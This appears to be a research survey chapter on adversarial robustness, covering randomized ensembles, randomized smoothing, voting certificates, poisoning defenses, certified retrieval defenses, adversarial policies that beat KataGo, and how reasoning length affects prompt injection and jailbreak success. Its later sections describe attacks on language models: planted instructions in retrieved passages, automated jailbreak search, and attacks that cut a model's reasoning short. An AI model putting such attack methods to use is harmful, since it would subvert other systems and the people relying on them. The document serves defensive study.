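Randomness can also create new errors. Tramèr and colleagues broke a digit classifier with a 5% to 10% error rate by resending inputs. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 64% to 88% after 20 independent tries and 92% to 99.5% after 50.

A perturbation makes this much faster. The researchers averaged over 100 random draws instead of the classifier's usual ten, and built adversarial digits that each fooled both the classifier and its detector about 90% of the time. They suspected that the classifier's noise caused the other 10% of attempts to fail, so they fixed the random draws. This did not change the classifier's accuracy, and the attack then succeeded every time. The randomness had been stopping the attack about as often as it caused errors on ordinary digits.

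A defender could derive the random draws from the image itself, so that repeating an image always gives the same answer. But the attacker could get fresh draws by changing one pixel by one brightness step.

### Choosing one member at random

A randomized ensemble, or mixture, holds several models and picks one at random to answer each call. Unlike a vote, it takes no more compute per call than a single model. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) gave a theoretical argument for it in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They treat attack and defense as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to move each image within the perturbation budget. The attacker incurs a small penalty λ for every image moved.

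They prove that any deterministic classifier does worse in this game than some mixture of two classifiers. The defender takes the original classifier, finds the best attack on it, and adds a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack, so an attack on one should fail on the other. In their illustration, an attacker can fool the best ordinary classifier on eight points, an adversarially trained one on seven, and the mixture on an average of 6.5.

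The theorem requires the second classifier's weight to be smaller than λ, the penalty for an attack. The attacker would therefore gain less than the penalty by fooling only that classifier, and so doesn't try. Standard robustness tests have no such penalty, so the attacker would also use attacks that fool only the second classifier.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture that used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a network trained on the first one's adversarial examples 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. The attack followed the gradient of the average loss, which it could compute exactly because the mixture had only two networks.

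Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that following the average gradient can make a randomized ensemble look more robust than it is. Suppose two linear classifiers have weight vectors at right angles, each fails when the image moves a distance m directly against it, and the attack's budget is 1.2m. Following the average gradient moves the image diagonally, only 0.85m against each classifier, so neither fails and the mixture looks perfectly robust. Moving the image directly against one classifier makes that classifier fail, so the mixture is wrong half the time.

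Their attack, ARC, takes the members in turn, starting with the one the system uses most. It estimates the smallest change that would fool that member, combines it with the perturbation found so far, and keeps the result if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy. They prove that for linear classifiers, ARC finds an adversarial example whenever one exists for an image that all the members classify correctly, while the average-loss search may miss it. The table shows accuracy under attack for mixtures built by Pinot and colleagues' method, with perturbations of up to 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

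| Images | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The gains turned into losses on every dataset, and for all five network designs tested on CIFAR-10. The mixtures used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time, and 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, so on CIFAR-10 the second network seems to have contributed nothing under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the weights, using the adversarially trained network alone was always best.

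This doesn't make every mixture useless. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a mixture to help, along with limits on how much it can, and proposes a way to train such ensembles. For two members that the system uses equally often, one can work out the condition directly. Let b be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member, but not both with the same perturbation. Let c₁ be the share on which only the first member is vulnerable, and c₂ the share on which only the second is. The mixture is right half the time on all of these images. The first member alone would be right on the c₂ images and the second on the c₁ images, so the mixture beats both when

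b > |c₁ − c₂|.

Mixing two equally strong members that fail under different perturbations is therefore worthwhile, while pairing a strong member with a weak one usually lowers accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag's test of three DVERGE networks is consistent with this. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, but none of those made against itself. The mixture kept 14.9% accuracy under ARC, more than any member alone but far less than a single adversarially trained network. This accuracy also implies that, for each of at least 55% of the images, a single perturbation fooled all three networks, despite the low transfer between them.

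### One attempt or many

The protection a mixture gives depends on how many attempts the attacker has. Suppose a system has 100 linear members at right angles to each other, each of which fails when the image moves a distance m. Fooling k of them takes a distance of m√k. The table compares the chance of a wrong answer on one attempt when the system picks a member at random and when it takes a majority vote.

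| Distance the attacker can move | Random member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1% | 0% |
| 5m | 25% | 0% |
| 7.2m | 51% | 100% |
| 10m | 100% | 100% |

An attacker with a budget of 7.2m and a single attempt does better against the vote, which is certain to fail, than against the random member, which fails about half the time. With a budget of 5m and ten attempts, the attacker does better against the random member, which has a 94% chance of failing at least once, while the vote never fails. Even with a budget of m, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

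Randomness helps most when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker. In one of Goodfellow's examples, a guarded building uses face recognition, and someone wearing glasses designed to fool it may be arrested if they fail. If the attack works only half the time, they may well stay away. In his other example, someone uploads fake images to a detector from many anonymous accounts and needs only one to pass. Randomness gives almost no protection there, and may make things worse by letting through an image that a fixed detector would always have caught.

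Taking a majority vote over many random draws makes random failures rarer, but it helps against a determined attacker only if no input within the perturbation budget is misclassified in more than half of the draws. Randomized smoothing can prove this for small perturbations.

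## Proofs that many calls can give robustness

A vote over many calls can withstand an attacker who knows everything about it if the attacker can change only a limited share of the votes. One method adds enough random noise to each copy of the input that a small perturbation makes little difference. Another gives each call only part of the input, so an attacker who controls one part can affect only some of the calls. Researchers have proved certified robustness for both, however the attacker searches and however many queries they make.

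### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, called the base classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lecuyer and others proved a robustness guarantee for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) later derived the exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

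Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the most likely label to a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. No perturbation shorter than R, measured as straight-line distance, can change the winner of the vote, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a fraction p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

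The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. The noise along any one direction has a typical size of σ, so a perturbation that is short compared with σ leaves the clouds mostly overlapping. With σ at 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.25, they overlap by 80%. Cohen and colleagues then asked which base classifier would lose the most votes when the cloud moves, among all those that start with a share of pA. With two labels, it is a linear classifier whose boundary lies at right angles to the perturbation, and its share of correct votes falls to

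Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where ‖δ‖ is the perturbation's length. If the share starts at 90%, it falls to 78% at a length of 0.25, 61% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.64. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the vote holds up to that point. The formula is also the best possible, because anyone who knows only pA and pB can't rule out a classifier that fails just beyond R.

Smoothing would add nothing in the linear toy model, because for a linear base classifier the vote over noisy copies gives exactly the same answers as the classifier alone. Neural networks gain from smoothing because their boundaries are irregular. If an adversarial example lies in a small pocket of errors, most of its noisy copies land outside the pocket and outvote the rest.

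The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but R is useful only if the classifier recognises very noisy images. Ordinary networks don't, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The method reduces defending against attackers to handling random errors, which ordinary training and voting do well.

### What the extra calls are for

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 calls to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence. They then took pB to be at most 1 minus that bound. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At their lowest noise level, answering without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 calls, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 calls, it abstained on 1%.

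More calls let the defender prove more of the robustness that the smoothed classifier already has, but they don't make it more robust. The certified radius grows slowly with the number of calls. Even if every call returns the same label, 1,000 calls can certify a radius of only 2.46σ, and 100,000 calls a radius of 3.81σ, which is about 55% larger.

The certificate also applies to the vote over infinitely many copies, which the real system only approximates. An attacker can stay inside the radius and still push the vote close to a tie, which makes the system abstain. Each answer also has up to a 0.1% chance of differing from the infinite vote, so a system that accepts unlimited repeats of the same image needs a stricter limit on that chance.

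The table shows the best certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet at each radius, and the same system's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Their summary table lists σ = 0.5 and 57% in the third row, but 100,000 calls can't certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. A later test of the same training method at σ = 1 gave 19.4% and 43.6%, so the listed values are almost certainly a mistake.

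These radii are small. A perturbation of length 1 could change one number by the full brightness range, or a thousand numbers by eight steps each. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a photograph changes each by a third of a brightness step. RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 per pixel allows perturbations of length up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

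The gap comes from the number of dimensions. The length of a fixed change to every pixel grows in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and the noise has to grow with it. To certify 8/255 per pixel on ImageNet with pA at 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2, about five times the difference between black and white. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger version of the same picture stays recognisable under heavier noise, which offsets part of this. The offset seems too small, since their accuracy was already 23 points lower at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.25.

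### Smoothing an ensemble

Because smoothing needs a base classifier that is steady under random noise, it gives ordinary ensembles a job they are good at. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, averaged the raw scores of several networks on each noisy copy and then took the vote over copies. Their networks differed only in the random choices made during training. If ζ is the correlation between two networks' reactions to the noise, averaging k of them multiplies the variance of the ensemble's reaction by

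(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

This expression also limited averaging in the linear toy model, and here too it levels off, at ζ. The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 for three radii. The "average radius" counts images the system gets wrong as 0.

| Training of the networks | Number | Unaltered | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 1 | 65.8% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0.535 |
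| Noisy images | 10 | 69.0% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0.648 |
| Noisy images, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 1 | 63.2% | 36.0% | 16.4% | 0.708 |
| Noisy images, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | 10 | 65.0% | 38.6% | 19.8% | 0.756 |
| Adversarial examples with noise | 1 | 52.6% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 0.707 |
| Adversarial examples with noise | 10 | 52.4% | 38.8% | 25.0% | 0.730 |

Ensembles helped most when the single network was weakest. The average radius rose by 21% for plain noise training but by only 3% for adversarial training. Three to five networks gave most of the gain.

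Extra networks were a better use of computation than extra noisy copies. In the researchers' statistical model, going from one network to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%, while giving one network 50 times as many copies raised it by 28%. Three small networks also beat one large network with more than twice as many parameters. To save computation, the researchers stopped sampling once a target radius was clearly reachable or out of reach, and skipped the remaining networks when the first few agreed. For some radii, this made certification up to 67 times faster.

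The last radius in the table, 1.75, just covers the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 per pixel, so the best ensemble is provably right on 25% of images against any attack within that budget. The leaderboard model mentioned at the start was right on 66.10%, but without a proof. The ensemble also misclassifies or abstains on nearly half of unaltered images.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, measured gains of about the same size and called them marginal. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, one network had a certified accuracy of 21.9% and a plain average of three had 24.2%. They also worked out when averaging should help. Let m be the members' average lead for the correct label over some other label, g the average gradient of that lead, and β a limit on how fast the members' gradients can change. The ensemble withstands every perturbation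 of length up to r if, for every wrong label,

‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

If β is 0, the members are linear and the condition reduces to the toy model's rule that the distance to an error is the score divided by the length of the averaged weights. For ordinary networks, β is so large that the condition guarantees almost nothing. Averaging a network's confidences over noise caps β at 2/σ², so differences between members' gradients can strengthen the guarantee. Yang and colleagues therefore trained three members to have different gradients and large leads on noisy images, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 rose to 30.3%. Diversity training alone had failed against direct attacks, so the improvement depends on averaging over noise.

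*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports far higher numbers for a different budget, the sum of all the changes to an image. At a sum of 3.0, which could move every number in a CIFAR-10 image by a quarter of a brightness step, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested against. It also claims to certify nearly ten times faster. The method passes the noise through a locally linearized version of the network, and a certificate that relies on an approximation may be wrong wherever the approximation is poor. The 2019 guarantee needs no assumption about the network. Other researchers need to check a jump of more than 50 points before anyone relies on it.

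### The voting bound

Smoothing limits how much a perturbation can affect each noisy copy. A simpler kind of proof applies when the attacker can reach only some of the calls but has full control over those.

Suppose label A gets more votes than any other, label B comes second, and the attacker can change up to k votes in any way. Changing one vote takes at most one from A and adds at most one to B, so it reduces A's lead by at most two. After k changes the lead is still at least

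n_A − n_B − 2k,

where n_A and n_B are the original counts. If the original lead is more than 2k, A stays ahead of B. It also stays ahead of every other label, since none of them started closer. An 8 to 2 vote has a lead of 6, so it survives two corrupted voters, who can at worst make it 6 to 4. A third could make it 5 to 5.

Unlike the usual argument for voting, the proof doesn't assume that the voters' errors are independent. It holds even if the corrupted voters coordinate and the attacker knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. Averaging confidences gives a similar bound, because each confidence lies between 0 and 1, so one call can shift the gap between two labels' total confidences by at most two. Averaging raw scores gives no such bound, since one call could return an arbitrarily large score.

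The bound also covers ensembles whose members have their own certificates. If three of five members provably keep the correct label within the budget, the attacker can change only the other two votes, so the majority vote stays correct. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) notes that none of the diversity-trained ensembles it reviewed offered any certificate.

 

Combining certified models does not always preserve their guarantees. A cascade tries its members in order and returns the first answer that comes with a certificate. Suppose the first network has no certificate for a photograph and the second certifies "cat". After a small change to the photograph, the first network might certify "dog", and the cascade would return "dog" without consulting the second network, which would still correctly answer "cat". *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*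 (Mangal et al., 2022) showed that this makes the certificates of such cascades unsound, so an input certified as safe can have an adversarial example within the budget.

### Calls that each receive part of an image

Some attackers can change one area of an image as much as they like but nothing outside it, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) defends against this by showing the model a single vertical strip of the image in each call, with the rest blanked out. The defense makes one call for every possible position of the strip and returns the label with the most votes.

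A square patch m pixels wide can overlap at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 8 of the 32 strips of width 4. By the voting bound, the answer is safe if it leads by more than 16 votes. The system can make all 32 calls, so the certificate is exact and involves no sampling.

Keeping the visible pixels together makes a call less likely to include an attacked pixel. Suppose an image is 8 by 8 pixels, the patch is 3 by 3, and each call receives four pixels. A call includes at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time if the four are chosen at random, and 25% of the time if they form a 2 by 2 block. Neighbouring pixels also give the classifier more information than scattered ones.

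For patches 5 pixels wide on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images, with 83.8% accuracy on unaltered ones. The earlier certified method had reached 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with patches 42 pixels wide, they certified only 13.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images was 44.6%. An uncertified defense had much better reported results on patches of that size until a stronger attack cut its accuracy to 14%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was still 71%, far higher than that of the certified defense.

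According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), using vision transformers as the base classifier improves certified robustness and reduces the computation without a substantial loss of ordinary accuracy. The defense still relies on the assumption about the patch. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that real disturbances, such as artefacts in medical scans, may be irregular or scattered over several regions. An attacker who can change every pixel by 8/255 affects all 32 strips, so the voting bound gives no guarantee.

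### Voters trained on separate data

The same bound applies to data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data instead of the input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts using a rule that depends only on each example's content. It then trains one classifier on each part and takes the most common answer. Adding or removing a training example changes one part, and so at most one vote. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can change two votes.

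At least half of the test digits in MNIST kept a certified answer against more than 500 inserted images. Certifying an answer against 500 insertions requires a lead of about 1,000 votes, so the ensemble needs at least 1,000 classifiers, each trained on 60 digits or fewer. A classifier can learn something useful about digits from 60 examples but very little about photographs, which probably explains why the figure for CIFAR-10 was only nine insertions. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every classifier can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 figure rises to more than 300 changed labels.

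If a classifier needs n examples to learn a task, partition voting can train at most N/n voters on N examples, and about N/(2n) poisoned examples can overturn even a unanimous vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if its conjecture about the limits of all defenses is true and the voters learn as efficiently as possible, no method can beat partition voting by more than a constant factor. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by reusing each example in several voters in a planned way.

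Smoothing does much worse on this problem because it works poorly in high dimensions. One method added noise to the training images and measured the total change over the whole training set. For a set of 13,007 digits, its largest reported certificate was equivalent to changing 2 pixels.

Partition voting can make 1,000 classifiers provably safe from 500 poisoned training examples, but it gives no guarantee against ordinary adversarial examples. Every voter receives an altered test image, and Szegedy and colleagues found that networks trained on separate halves of MNIST still shared many errors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition voting protects against a hidden trigger in a test image only on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

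### Isolating retrieved text

Language models often answer questions from passages that a search tool retrieves, and anyone who can publish a web page may be able to get a malicious passage into the results. If the model reads all the passages together, a single malicious one can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) splits the passages into groups, makes a separate call for each group and combines the answers, so one malicious passage affects only one of these answers. The robustness guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system, including the user's question.

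Combining free text is harder than counting labels, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer. One of their methods extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and keeps only those that appear in enough answers. A last call writes the final answer from those keywords without access to the passages. The other method combines the calls' probabilities for each next word, which limits each call's influence because no call can give a word a probability above 1.

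On a set of questions about recent events, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for the same kind of model with no defense. It certified 38% of answers, mostly in tests with one malicious passage among ten. The defense reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 90% to about 10%. Certified defenses usually reduce accuracy, but this one probably didn't because several search results often contain the same fact.

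Xiang and colleagues don't try to recover the right answer when malicious passages outnumber the useful ones, which no method that relies on the passages can do. Their method also has difficulty with questions that can be answered only by combining facts from two passages, if those passages go to different calls. The guarantee covers the passages but not the question, which every call reads.

### Why these schemes work when ordinary ensembles fail

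In an ordinary ensemble, every member receives the whole altered input. The voting bound then gives no guarantee, because the attacker may control all N votes and no lead can be larger than 2N. The defender has to rely on the members failing on different inputs, and the attacks on EMPIR, the specialists and the diversity-trained ensembles show how unreliable that is. The certified schemes don't need the members to have learned different things, because they limit what the attacker can do to each call, either by masking the perturbation with noise or by keeping it out of most calls.

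Christiano's meta-execution is loosely similar, since no copy of the agent sees the whole input. But a vote requires each call to answer the full question from its own fragment, as a classifier may recognise a cat from one strip of a photograph. In Christiano's scheme the copies do different small tasks and pass their results to one another, so one corrupted copy may affect many others. His attacker also writes the entire message, so every fragment comes from the attacker and the voting bound gives no protection. Christiano hoped that the fragments would be harmless separately, but none of these proofs supports that.

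The certified schemes also differ from security amplification in how protection grows. Within the budget they do better than Christiano asked, because no bad input exists, so even a billionfold longer search would fail. They guarantee nothing outside the budget, and extra calls don't steadily increase the budget they can cover. For poisoning, the number of poisoned examples the vote can tolerate grows at best in proportion to the number of voters, until each has too little data to learn from. For patches, the patch touches the same share of strips however finely the defender slides the window.

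Defenders also must choose the budget before they know what an attacker will do. A certificate for short perturbations doesn't cover a rotated picture, and one for a single sticker doesn't cover two stickers on opposite sides. *Position* (2025) makes this objection in its full title, which states that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Horváth and colleagues concede that their results don't extend to realistic perturbations and warn that someone might use such certificates to persuade regulators that a system is safe in general.

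## Robustness of systems that spend more calls on one answer

Voting runs a network many times on the same question and counts the answers. Go programs and reasoning models also use one network many times per decision, but each call builds on earlier ones. These systems get much better at ordinary tasks when they make more calls. They are the nearest thing to a test of security amplification, because researchers can increase the number of calls and measure how often an attacker still succeeds.

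Attacks on Go programs and language models have no perturbation budget in the sense used for images. An attacker in Go may play any legal move, and someone attacking a language model may write anything in the part of the input they control.

### How a Go program uses its network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

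To choose a move, KataGo builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree. It calls the network on that position and uses the resulting estimate to update every position along the path. Each such pass is called a visit and takes about one network call. Moves that lead to bad positions get fewer visits as the search goes on, and KataGo normally plays the move with the most visits at the end.

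KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess matches the outcome of the search and its estimate matches the result of the game, and the next search starts from the improved network. In effect, the program compresses thousands of calls into one and repeats the process, much like Christiano's rounds of amplification. But self-play rewards only winning and was not designed to remove the weaknesses a determined attacker might find.

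In ordinary play, KataGo's network without search is about as strong as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

### An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't see its weights or compute gradients. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end games too early. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule about when it may end a game.

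They then trained a new attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the ring. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but very slowly. It won 2.7% of games at 4,096 visits and 28% at ten million, so 2,400 times as much search raised its odds of winning about 14-fold. If the odds kept growing at that rate, holding this attacker to one win in twenty would take about a trillion visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so a trillion would take more than ten years. This extrapolation is rough, since the last two win rates are based on 50 games each. It may also overestimate the defense, because the attacker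 had trained only against searches of up to 131,072 visits.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. In the games KataGo lost, its network typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture.

This probably explains why thousands of calls add so little robustness. The calls evaluate different positions, but the ring is on the board in nearly all of them, so the network makes the same mistake nearly every time. The search corrects the estimate only when it reaches positions where the ring is gone, but it spends most of its visits on moves the network already rates highly. The errors are correlated, as in a vote where every model classifies the same altered image.

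The weakness wasn't specific to KataGo. With no further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even when he gave the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat almost anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

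The attacking program chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would play like KataGo, whereas a person could adjust to how other programs play. Its low transfer rate was therefore not evidence that those programs lacked the weakness.

### Three attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 games against the original attacker using 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program. The retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

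Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after more training, along with two others. In one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the ring weakness came from the network's design. They trained new attackers against each of the three defenses and defeated them all.

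| Go program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defense | 97% | 72% at 10 million | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% | 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
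| Vision transformer | not given | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The 10% for the original attacker is lower than the earlier 14% because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The last figure is high because they trained the transformer only briefly, though they estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

For the three defended programs whose win rates were measured at two amounts of search, searching 16 times as much multiplied the odds of beating the attacker by between two and five. The undefended KataGo's odds rose by a factor of about 2.6 for each sixteenfold increase. The defenses mainly raised the programs' starting odds, and extra search helped about as much as it did without them.

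Tseng and colleagues propose judging a Go program by how fast its win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more. Their baseline is how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest attackers, none of the defended programs' win rates rose as fast as this baseline, though they did better against some others. One new attacker, trained with under 5% of the compute used to train the program from the nine-round defense, won 81% of games against that program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

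A different attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It induced the program to give away two stones for nothing, but this attack failed at higher visit counts. More search can therefore defend well against one attack and poorly against another, and the attacker chooses which to use.

Most of the successful attacks were still versions of the ring. People see little difference between the versions, and an amateur can defend against all of them almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring first. The programs learned to beat each version they encountered without learning the general idea. Another group working at the same time built a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer that was more robust than a conventional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

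In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, which favours the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained against a large enough collection of attacks might become fully robust, if someone found a way to generate varied attacks with less computing. After nine rounds, the program had become weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the 2022 KataGo it started from.

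### Reasoning models and clear rules

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per call to its network, which reads the whole input and everything written so far. A reasoning model first writes out its working, which the user often can't see, and then writes its answer. If the working is 16,000 tokens long, the model has made 16,000 calls before it starts the answer.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They varied how much the model reasoned and how much effort the attacker made, measured for instance by the length of the attacker's text or the number of attempts. They recorded how often the attack succeeded for each combination. They did no adversarial training for these tasks.

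In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as the correct answer plus one. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most tests where the model read web pages containing planted instructions.

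These tasks have a clear rule that the model can check its answer against. The results were much worse for harmful requests, where even people disagree about which answers break the rules. For these requests, an automated attacker usually found a wording that worked within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model, because many of the answers contained information with legitimate uses and may not have violated OpenAI's policies. That is a fair point, but an overseer judging an AI system's outputs will often face this kind of ambiguity.

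Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content policies at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They stopped after finding 20 successful prompts per level. The average number of attempts per success roughly doubled, from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, and was 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the middle three. With only 20 successes per level, chance alone could explain the differences among the middle levels. Prompts that had worked at the other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

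More reasoning also didn't help on every question. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. In some of these cases, the model seemed stuck in unproductive loops. Some attacks made the models reason less, which hurt o1-mini more than o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

### Altered images

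The gains were smaller for adversarial images. Zaremba and colleagues gave a version of o1 that accepts images pictures that had been altered by up to 16/255 to fool other models. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) read those results as showing that attack success fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. They argue that extra computation helps only if the model can already make sense of the altered input, which usually requires adversarial training.

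Researchers asked several models to label the same altered pictures, with and without step-by-step reasoning. For an ordinary model, reasoning raised accuracy by 12.5 points on unaltered pictures and 6.5 on altered ones. For a model with extensive adversarial training, it raised accuracy by 10.5 points on unaltered pictures and 11 on altered ones. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model without such training, gained only half a point on altered pictures.

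McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks in which the prompt told the model to trust a written description over the picture. Stating the description five times rather than never raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 25 to 63 for the adversarially trained model and from 6 to 7 for the ordinary one. Stating it once produced most of the increase for the adversarially trained model.

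These attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. In one example, the successful attack made a round ball look like a box, so the correct answer had arguably changed. The attacks also stopped after 100 steps, so a longer search might have succeeded where these failed.

### When longer reasoning makes attacks easier

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the language experiments on 12 open models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off when it reached the budget and made the model continue if it stopped early. On prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a text the model is processing for someone else, QwQ-32B ignored the planted instruction about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and 75% at the largest. How often it kept a secret contained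 in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. For harmful requests, longer reasoning made little difference, as with OpenAI's models.

The results reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for failures in the reasoning itself. One model, R1-Qwen-14B, fell from about 90% robustness to prompt injection at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. They explain this with a simple bound. If each token has at least a probability p of containing something the attacker wants, the chance that at least one of L tokens does is at least

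1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

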